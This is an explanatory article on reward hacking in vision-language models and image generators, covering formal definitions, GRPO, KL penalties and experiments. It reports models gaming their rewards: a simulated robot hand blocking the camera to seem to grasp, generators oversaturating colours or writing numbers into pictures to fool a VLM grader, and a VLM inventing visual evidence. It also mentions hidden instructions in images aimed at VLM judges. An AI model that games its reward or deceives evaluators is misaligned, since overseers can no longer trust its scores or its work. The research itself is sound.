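# Reward hacking in vision-language and image-generating models

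## What reward hacking means when images are involved

Reward hacking is a failure of machine-learning training in which a model's score keeps rising while its work stops improving or gets worse. It happens because developers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train the model to maximize an automatic score that matches their goals only for some outputs. Well-known early examples come from video games and simulated robots. The same failure now occurs in models that answer questions about images and in models that generate them.

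One of the early examples of reward hacking involved images. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray announcing joint work with DeepMind, described a simulated robot trained to grasp objects. People trained it by watching pairs of short video clips and picking the better one. The robot learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team stopped this particular trick by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth. The robot didn't need any notion of deception to mislead honest raters, because they were judging a flat image from one viewpoint, where a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it.

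### How preferences become a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full but leaves out the grasping example. The system consists of a policy, which is the model in training, and a reward model, a separate network that uses people's choices to learn how to score any clip of the policy's behaviour. The policy trains to maximise that score. The score is a proxy reward, an automatic stand-in for the intended objective, which for the robot was a real grip on the object.

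The reward model learns by a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If it gives two outputs the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer output 1 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Here a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead means about 95%.

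This loss depends only on the gap between scores, and the labels don't record why a person chose one output over another. If the pictures people picked also tended to have stronger colours, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring strong colours higher. The labels also don't determine the score of an output unlike anything the raters saw. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, repeating the same rally endlessly.

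Proxy rewards come from several sources, including people's choices. A developer can also prompt a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, to grade an output or choose between two. A VLM used this way is called a VLM judge. A rule-based reward is simpler. It uses a short program to check, for example, whether the answer matches a key or the output follows a required format. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that all of these share one weakness. Each gives the same score to outputs that differ in ways people care about, so a sound proof and a fabricated argument can score equally.

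A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the scores to change the model's behaviour. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text. For each prompt, the model being trained produces a group of outputs, 64 in that paper. The algorithm takes each output's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the update depends on how each output compares with the others from the same prompt.

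Dividing by the spread of the scores can magnify trivial differences between images. Suppose four images for one prompt are equally good but differ slightly in saturation, so they score 9.00, 9.01, 9.02 and 9.03. After the division, the differences are exactly as large as they would be for scores of 9, 10, 11 and 12. A faint bias towards colour therefore affects the update as much as a strong one when nothing else separates the images.

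GRPO usually comes with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an output and the probability the starting model gave it, taken over outputs the policy now produces. Training maximises, roughly, the reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a weight the developer sets (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). Older methods subtract the penalty from the reward at each word fragment, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the loss. Both are meant to keep the policy near outputs on which the reward is still reliable.

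### Writing about images and making them

The word "multimodal" covers two different settings. In one, the policy is a VLM that receives an image and a question and writes an answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that easily computed rewards for this task check keywords, format or the answer string, while the image, the main evidence, is the hardest thing to check. One of their trained models gave the right answer about a chart but made up the visual evidence for it. In another run, where they rewarded chart answers for format alone, the reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold.

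In the other setting, the policy is an image generator that produces a picture from a text prompt. Because a picture has no answer key, the reward has to come from a substitute. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones: reward models that estimate beauty or human preference, VLM judges that compare the picture with the prompt, and object detectors that check for the objects named in the prompt.

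Hacking is easier to identify when a model answers questions about images than when it generates them. A person can usually check an answer about a chart by looking at the chart. Whether a picture has become worse is partly a matter of taste, and two reasonable people may disagree about the same over-bright landscape.

### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. When a proxy is hackable, a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

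Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a dirtier house above a cleaner one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer.

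Unhackability is a very strict standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies that choose their actions by probabilities, a non-constant proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem, requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. VLMs and image generators choose their outputs by probabilities that training shifts in small steps, so the first result seems the relevant one, although its proof covers only finite environments and a real network may not be able to reach every policy. If it applies, practically any reward for images is hackable, so the label is uninformative on its own. Skalse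 and colleagues also warn that a hackable reward need not lead to any hacking.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found Skalse's definition too restrictive and proposed one with a threshold. They start from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's own outputs, which excludes scores that were meaningless from the start. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did, so mediocre results alone do not qualify. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's.

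A related notion, overoptimisation, depends on whether true reward is falling, not on whether it is below its starting level. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. The gap between the two notions can be calculated from experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large text reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the small ones. The large model's score rose and then fell. When they drew many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the large model's score fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). Overoptimisation begins at the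 curve's peak, d = α/(2β). Hacking in Laidlaw's sense begins when the score falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Between those points, further optimisation makes the answers worse, but they are still better than the starting model's.

Experiments on images mostly concern some particular feature of the output, such as colour or length, and for reading them a working test with three conditions is more useful. A feature is a case of reward hacking if:

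1. adding it raises the score while the rest of the output stays the same;
2. adding it does not make the output better by the intended objective;
3. optimisation against that score makes it stronger or more common.

The robot hand is an example of reward hacking. Raters approved when the robot blocked the camera's view, even though it had grasped nothing, and training reinforced this behavior.

Each condition needs its own evidence. Testing condition 1 requires editing an output and scoring it again. Condition 2 requires a judgement that does not come from the same reward. Condition 3 requires at least a comparison of the model before and after training. A second run with a different reward is better, because training can shift a model's style for other reasons. For example, Hong and colleagues found that the same generator drifted towards vivid colour under a human-preference reward and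 towards plain, object-centred scenes when an object detector supplied the reward.

The test is less strict than Laidlaw's definition in one respect. A model can improve overall and still count as hacking its reward through one feature, if the part of the reward gain that comes through that feature brings no actual improvement.

### Errors, attacks and noise

A VLM that misreads a bar chart before any reinforcement learning has made an ordinary mistake, so condition 3 excludes it. Telling inherited mistakes from new ones takes some care. Yao and colleagues look only at cases where the trained model earns a higher reward than the starting model did on the same input, and measure what share of them a much larger VLM judges to be hacking. If that share is higher than the share over all cases, this is good evidence that training favours bad outputs. It doesn't quite show that training created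 each of them, because the starting model's answer may also have been unsound.

An attack by an outsider fails condition 3 for another reason. Somebody who hides an instruction in a picture to get a better grade from a VLM judge is exploiting a weakness in the judge, but no policy has learned anything. A policy could also learn to exploit that weakness during training, so a successful attack is a warning about training even though it isn't reward hacking.

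Noise is the easiest of these to confuse with hacking, because it too makes results fall short of the score. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Such random errors give a policy no feature to repeat. Gao and colleagues worked out what happens when the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, a fraction of a point of true reward, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the noise. With equal variances, that is half a point. True reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues saw the true score turn downwards, so noise of this kind could not fully explain their results.

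### When viewers like the colours

Saturated colour is hard to classify because many people like it. If viewers prefer a sunset with somewhat richer reds, adding them improves the picture by the viewers' own standards, so condition 2 fails and the training is working as intended. If training increases the saturation further, the same viewers may find the picture garish while the score keeps rising. Whether a particular increase in saturation is a hack therefore depends on the level that training actually reached.

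The answer also depends on the developer's goal. A lot of colour may be legitimate if the goal is to make images that a typical viewer would pick, but colour becomes a fault at a much lower level if the goal is a believable photograph of what the prompt describes.

It can be unclear whether a change in image style counts as reward hacking. Hong and colleagues trained a generator against a human-preference reward called HPS, and they regard its over-saturated images as reward hacking. Yet on the WISE benchmark the trained generator beat its starting model in consistency with the prompt (0.296 versus 0.242), realism (0.452 versus 0.355) and aesthetics (0.612 versus 0.379). If WISE is taken as the true reward, this is not hacking by Laidlaw's threshold. The three-condition test is inconclusive, because averages over whole images do not isolate the effect of colour. When Hong and colleagues added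 a second reward that penalised visible defects, realism rose further to 0.576, but aesthetics fell to 0.547. Which of the two trained models is better depends on the relative importance of realism and aesthetics. The narrower question about colour could be settled by showing new viewers the same picture at several levels of saturation and finding the point at which they stop preferring more.

Suppose a developer wants only image quality, but the proxy reward is quality plus twice the saturation.

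| Policy (invented) | Quality | Saturation | Proxy reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| A | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

Without a penalty, training favours B, the worst of the three. A and B are a reversed pair in Skalse's sense, and B is also worse than the starting model, so it counts as hacking by Laidlaw's definition too. With a KL penalty of weight β, A scores 9 − β and B scores 11 − 4β, so A scores higher when β is greater than 2/3. Above β = 1, however, the starting model's score of 8 is higher than A's as well, and training achieves nothing. The penalty is therefore useful only when β is between 2/3 and 1, and in practice nobody knows these numbers beforehand.

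The penalty measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of the reason. A policy C that has learned something difficult might have quality 9, saturation 1 and a KL divergence of 6. Its proxy reward is 11, the same as B's, but any positive penalty weight places it behind B, and a weight above 2/5 also places it behind A.

Experiments are consistent with this. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a text model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they found raised it slightly, to 16.81. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not yield more true reward at a given distance from the starting model, though they cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

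Long training runs weaken the restraint further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a text model with GRPO over thousands of steps and periodically replaced the reference model in the penalty with the latest policy, to give the policy room to explore. After each reset, the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved since then. If policy B became the reference, its KL divergence would drop from 4 to 0, and it would no longer be penalized for its extra saturation.

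## Colour, style and composition that raise an image generator's score

The invented reward in the last example explicitly included saturation. Developers of real image generators instead choose a score meant to measure beauty or agreement with the prompt, and don't notice that it is also biased towards strong colour, plain backgrounds or human figures. Which feature a generator exaggerates depends largely on the score its developers chose.

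### What the scores measure

Preference and aesthetic scorers estimate how much people would like a picture. Many build on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to represent a picture and its matching text similarly. HPS and PickScore adapt CLIP to data in which people chose between pictures. Aesthetic Score adds a small network on top of CLIP's image representation and rates beauty alone. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well several scorers predict people's choices on two preference datasets, where guessing would be right half the time. Plain CLIP picked the preferred image in 60.3% of cases, HPS in 72.9%, and a newer scorer called HP in 88.5%.

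Object detectors check whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns a detector's output into a reward. If the prompt asks for N objects and the detector finds n, the reward is 1 − |n − N|/N, so an image with three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75. For prompts about colour or position, a correct count earns part of the reward and the correct colour or position earns the rest. The reward doesn't depend on how good the objects look, as long as the detector recognises them.

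A VLM can also check whether a picture matches its prompt. For example, a fine-tuned outcome reward model (ORM) answers whether the image fits the prompt, and the probability of its answer is the score, while UnifiedReward writes a numerical rating. These models can handle prompts that a detector can't, such as a request for a traditional festival food, but they tend to give top scores to any picture with the right contents.

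### Four rewards, one generator

Hong and colleagues compared the three kinds of score on the same generator, the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. They trained it in four separate runs of about 3,000 steps, all on the same prompts: one with HPS, one with a detector called Grounding DINO, one with the ORM, and one with HPS and Grounding DINO together. During each run, they tracked the pictures on eight scores, including those they were not using for training in that run.

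Each reward raised its own family of scores and lowered others. Training on Grounding DINO or the ORM lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt agreement. PickScore and UnifiedReward, which measure overall preference and quality, did not rise steadily in any run. The HPS run was also unstable, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

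A fall in another score is weak evidence of reward hacking, because that score is a proxy too. A generator that has learned plain backgrounds may lose HPS points only because HPS rewards colour, and a viewer might not mind the plainer picture. Looking at the pictures is more informative. HPS training over-saturated the colours and often made the objects and their placement worse. The ORM led to the same plain, object-centred scenes as Grounding DINO. Such scenes suit a detector because a large object with nothing around it is easy to find. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS did not remove the saturation. Hong and colleagues think this is because gains in HPS still dominated the training.

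All four runs also produced malformed objects, such as tennis rackets that could not exist, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a universal pattern of reward hacking.

That label goes further than their evidence. The three-condition test requires that training make the feature stronger or more common, whereas Hong and colleagues found that none of the four rewards made distortions noticeably rarer. Their supplement has a more direct comparison on EvalAlign, a benchmark that rates how faithfully pictures follow reality. The untrained model scored 0.764, compared with 0.757 after HPS training, 0.756 after ORM training and 0.783 after Grounding DINO training. These differences are small and go in both directions. Most of the malformed rackets and limbs were probably ordinary mistakes that the model already made before training and that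 the rewards failed to correct. The saturation is a better candidate for hacking, because it appeared when HPS was in the reward, and the scenes were plain when it wasn't.

### Distortions that the scores miss

To find out why the rewards did not correct the distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair came from the same prompt, and people had labelled one picture as free of distortions and the other as distorted. A reward model got one point for scoring the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise.

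| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The accuracy column does not distinguish between scoring both pictures the same and preferring the distorted one. Grounding DINO and the ORM gave both pictures the same score in about seven pairs out of ten, and a tie neither rewards nor penalises a generator for distortion. In the remaining pairs, they favoured the clean picture about three times out of four. HPS never gave a tie, but it favoured the clean picture only about half the time. Aesthetic Score did so less than half the time, by a margin that chance would produce only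 about one time in fifty, so training on it could favour distorted pictures.

The pairs do not show that the distortion itself raised the score. In one pair, for a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS scored the clean picture 0.227 and the distorted one 0.290, but these were separate pictures that could also differ in colour, lighting and layout. A proper test would be to distort a clean picture and score it again.

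Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row, as a remedy. They ask an ordinary VLM, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They tuned only the wording of the question, not the model's weights. In each round, a language model examined pictures that the VLM had misjudged with the current wording, suggested reasons for the errors and rewrote the question. The best versions went on to the next round. The final wording instructed the VLM to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

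The 0.80 may be slightly inflated. Hong and colleagues tuned the instructions on about 200 generated pictures, some clean and some distorted. The test pairs are the same kind of material, and the paper describes no separation between the two sets. If they overlap, ArtifactReward was partly tested on pictures used to tune it. The effect is probably modest, because a few sentences of instructions can't hold the details of 200 pictures. But the other scorers had no such tuning, and the table doesn't show how much of ArtifactReward's lead comes from the wording and how much from asking a capable VLM about distortions at all. Testing the original one-line question on the same pairs would separate the two effects.

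### Compared with the untrained model

Better evidence for ArtifactReward comes from training with it and grading the results on another benchmark. On WISE, where GPT-4o is the grader, HPS training improved all three of the smaller Janus-Pro's grades, as the previous section described. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that HPS training made the pictures unrealistic. Hong and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment on a version with seven billion parameters.

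| Reward in training | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Consistency, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.445 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.442 | 0.598 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.676 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.426 | 0.582 |

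HPS training raised the smaller model's realism by about a tenth of a point and lowered the larger model's by 0.07, leaving the two close together at 0.452 and 0.475. This is probably because the small model's pictures were poor enough that almost any pressure towards what people like made them more believable, while the large model had more realism to lose. The same reward can therefore have opposite effects on weak and strong generators, so a result from one model size doesn't carry over to another.

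By Laidlaw's definition, whether the larger model's result is hacking depends on whether the true reward fell below its starting level, and that depends on how the WISE grades are weighted. WISE uses weights of 0.7 for consistency, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for aesthetics, and on that total HPS training lowered the model's score from 0.469 to 0.451. With equal weights, the average would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. The separate grades, which don't depend on the weights, show that HPS training made the pictures prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt.

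ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but somewhat lowered the grade for aesthetics. It helped less with the match to the prompt, which stayed just below the untrained model's. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS instead gave the larger model higher grades than the untrained one on all three measures, so the combined reward did somewhat better on this benchmark than the over-saturated examples suggest. However, all of these grades came from GPT-4o, a VLM judge with its own biases.

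### The same object count with worse pictures

*Flow-GRPO* provides a cleaner comparison, because only the KL penalty changes between runs. The generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Normally the same initial noise leads to the same picture. GRPO needs variety within a group, so Liu and colleagues added fresh noise at each step during training, in a way that in theory leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged.

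This also makes the KL penalty easy to compute. At each step the model predicts a direction in which to change the noisy picture, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the trained model's direction and the original model's. Liu and colleagues trained with three rewards: the GenEval benchmark's detector rules, the accuracy of the lettering on a sign, and PickScore. They then scored pictures from a separate set of prompts, using metrics other than the training reward. In the table below, DeQA rates technical image quality and ImageReward estimates human preference.

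| Reward in training | KL penalty | Result on that reward | Aesthetic Score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval rules | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval rules | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
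| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

(The first row gives the untrained model's results on the three rewards in order.)

Both runs reached 0.95 with the GenEval rules as the reward. DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward roughly halved in the run without the penalty, while DeQA hardly changed and ImageReward rose in the run with it.

Much of the gain on GenEval seems to be real. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on prompts with two to four objects and tested it on prompts with five or six, where accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On twenty kinds of object absent from training, the overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A generator that had only learned to exploit a flaw in the detector would probably not improve this much on unfamiliar prompts.

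The model trained without a penalty learned to count, but the quality of its pictures fell. Whether this is reward hacking depends on the definition. If image quality is part of the true reward, the model ended up worse than it started on a large part of that reward, and Laidlaw's definition could apply. The three-condition test requires that the damage itself raise the score, and the equal results of 0.95 give no sign of that. The reward didn't depend on image quality, and without a penalty nothing else preserved it. This problem needs a different remedy from a reward that increases with saturation. A constraint or a second reward can protect whatever the original reward leaves out, and the original can stay as it is.

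In the PickScore runs, every quality score in the table rose, even without a penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PickScore overlaps with the scores they used for checking. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. Scores calculated one picture at a time can't measure this loss of diversity, since a hundred copies of a good portrait have the same average score as the portrait. The evidence for the loss consists of sample pictures, and the comparison includes no measure of diversity, so it doesn't show how much variety the penalty preserved.

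### People and cartoons that nobody asked for

Reward models can also score the generator's internal representation. Stable Diffusion builds its picture in a compressed form, called a latent, and converts it into pixels only at the end. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that scores the latent directly, in order to use fewer computing resources. The model uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself as its backbone and was trained on about 800,000 preference pairs. In one training set-up, a step with this reward needed about half the peak memory of a step with HPSv3, a VLM-based scorer.

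The generator was optimised against Liu and colleagues' reward model, with PickScore kept aside as a check. Both scores rose at first, but in longer training PickScore levelled off or fell. By step 780, people were appearing in scenes whose prompts mentioned none, and pictures had drifted towards an animated or illustrated style when the prompt did not ask for realism. Liu and colleagues had noticed that the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher, which fits the first change. They also found that it favoured attractive pictures over plainer ones that followed the prompt more closely.

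Adding an unrequested person clearly departs from the prompt. The animated style is less clearly a fault, because a prompt that specifies no style allows a cartoon, and the problem is getting one nearly every time. Liu and colleagues illustrate both problems with selected pictures but report no rates, so we can't tell how common either was. The cause could be the latent representation or biases in the preference data. Comparing the results with those from a pixel-based scorer trained on the same pairs and run for as many steps would help to separate the two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some defects visible in the pixels may be hard to detect in the latent representation.

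### How small differences become large updates

Even a faint bias of this kind can affect training as much as a strong one, because GRPO divides each picture's difference from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that picture. Preference scorers often give similar pictures almost the same score. If three pictures score 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, the average is 0.282 and the standard deviation is about 0.0008, so the advantages are roughly −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

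Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of reward hacking in image generators. They show that, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the size of the update contains a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their experiments, training on a version of HPS produced over-saturated pictures, and training on UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark ones.

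Magnifying tiny score differences can't by itself explain why every picture moves towards stronger colour. If the differences were random, they would push the generator in different directions for different prompts and largely cancel out. The scorer must therefore give stronger colour a consistently higher score, even if only by a thousandth of a point.

Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A separate model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of the other pictures that it beats:

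wᵢ = (number of pictures that picture i beats) / (G − 1),

where G is the size of the group. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread the rewards out between 0 and 1, and that it is easier to say which of two similar pictures is better than to give each a well-calibrated score.

The wider spread has less effect than it seems to, because GRPO normalises the win rates too. If the comparisons put our three pictures in a clear order, their win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1. The advantages are again −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so three almost identical pictures still produce a full-size update.

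Win rates do help with outliers. If one picture in a group of 16 exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets a far higher score than the other 15, which are all about equal, its advantage is close to √15, or 3.9. With win rates from a strict ordering, the top picture's advantage is √(3(G − 1)/(G + 1)), which is 1.6 for a group of 16 and stays below 1.74 for a group of any size. A single exploit therefore changes the generator less. Inconsistent comparisons can also cancel out. In a group of three, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have a win rate of 0.5 and the group produces no update.

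A comparison model with a consistent bias toward saturated colour would still rank more saturated pictures higher, and the generator would still learn to produce them. The method therefore depends on the comparison model being less biased than the scorer it replaces. Wang and colleagues report less hacking and an overall gain of 5.84% on UniGenBench, their own benchmark, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. The benchmark measures how well pictures follow the prompt, so the gain is only weak evidence about colour.

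### Limiting the update

A KL penalty is the most common restraint on image generators. *Flow-GRPO* reports that it preserves most of the image quality while reaching nearly the same reward. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the run with it eventually matched the reward of the run without it and produced better pictures, though it took longer to train. Gao and colleagues found otherwise for text, in a very different set-up. Liu and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, and they still saw occasional hacking on certain prompts.

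GRPO has a second restraint built in, called clipping. For every step in the making of a picture, the algorithm divides the probability that the updated model gives to that step by the probability that the earlier model gave it. When a picture scored above average, the update pushes this ratio up, but it stops pushing once the ratio passes a limit slightly above 1. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that in flow-matching models this limit almost never takes effect. The logarithm of the ratio is

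−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt) − Δμ·z / (σ√Δt),

where Δμ is the difference between the two models' predictions for the step, σ²Δt is the variance of the added noise (this σ is unrelated to the spread of rewards) and z is the random noise itself. The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive, so it drags the ratio below 1 and away from the upper limit. In the *Flow-GRPO* runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the share of ratios above the limit was zero. The algorithm was restraining its pushes away from bad pictures at the final step and never its pushes towards good ones.

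Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between image models and language models. But the average log ratio is negative for any two models that differ, including language models, so the problem must be the size of the shift relative to the spread of the ratios and the clipping limits.

The correction removes the first term and rescales the second, which leaves −Δμ·z. A further adjustment evens out the influence of the steps, reducing the variation in the size of their updates from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold. Wang and colleagues then compared runs with and without the correction, all without a KL penalty. They tracked an average of three quality scores, set so that the untrained model scores 1.

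| Model and reward in training | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval rules | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, lettering | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval rules | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, lettering | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The two runs in each pair scored nearly the same on the training rewards. In the lettering task, the uncorrected model's text filled more and more of the picture until little else was left, and the correction prevented this. With the GenEval rules, the corrected Stable Diffusion model still fell well below its starting quality over 1,860 steps, even though the limits on each update were working. Wang and colleagues say their method can't remove hacking caused by faults in the reward model.

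Such averages can also be misleading. In the PickScore row, the uncorrected model scored 1.16, well above the untrained one, but its pictures had distorted bodies and nearly the same face for every random seed.

### Stopping early and combining rewards

Early stopping takes little effort and would work well in some cases. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone and tracked three other scores, including the preference scores HPS and HP. By step 200, CLIP had risen by 3.4%, while HPS and HP had each fallen by less than 0.1%. By step 400, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP 4.4%. Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain seen at step 400, with almost no loss in HPS or HP.

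To stop training in time, the developer needs a second score that falls when the pictures get worse. In the PickScore runs, the checking scores kept rising while the faces became alike, so they would not have shown when to stop. Prompts also reach their limits at different times, so any single stopping point will be too late for some and too early for others. Ba and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of attainable scores varied a great deal between prompts.

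They also argue that hacking arises because common training losses use one global target for all prompts, in the form of a constant minus the reward. The constant disappears when the loss is differentiated, so its value has no effect on training. Such a loss doesn't account for the highest score each prompt can legitimately reach, so training keeps pushing the score up even when the generator can raise it only by hacking the reward.

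Their alternative gives every prompt its own target and uses several rewards at once. Before training, the generator makes a set of pictures for each prompt. The method keeps the Pareto front, meaning every picture that no other picture in the set beats on one reward without scoring lower on another. Training then moves weaker pictures towards the front's scores, which the generator has already reached. GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse and removes any weak reward that causes it, and training resumes from an earlier checkpoint. These steps make training considerably more complex, and they rely on another VLM's judgement of what counts as collapse.

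Adding rewards together is easier, but the results depend on the weights chosen. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO helped the larger Janus-Pro on WISE, but pictures from the smaller one still had saturated colour. Every extra scorer also adds computation at each step. Rewards that share a bias don't correct each other, so two scorers that reward strong colour will both give an over-bright picture a high score.

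Balancing a reward's goals is harder for video, where Liu and colleagues list realism, smoothness and coherence as goals to weigh against each other. A nearly motionless clip is smooth and coherent, so a reward that emphasised those two goals could lead a generator to reduce movement. This is a prediction from the reward's design, though, because their experiments covered only still images.

Ba and colleagues measured the share of a generator's pictures that beat a baseline on every reward at once. With their method, the share was 48% for two rewards and 17% for four, even though people preferred the method's pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons. Average scores can rise even when pictures do worse on some rewards, because a large gain on one reward can outweigh small losses on the others.

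## Marks and written text in a picture that raise its score

An image generator can also raise its score by writing text in the picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) found this in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. In one picture, the generator drew eight turtles and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them. The reward depended on a VLM, which treated the writing as evidence of the right number.

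### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues computed the reward in two stages. LLaVA, an early open VLM, generated a short description of each picture, and a measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt. BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context. They used the recall version, which finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities. A description therefore scores well if it contains something close to every word of the prompt, and extra words lower the score little.

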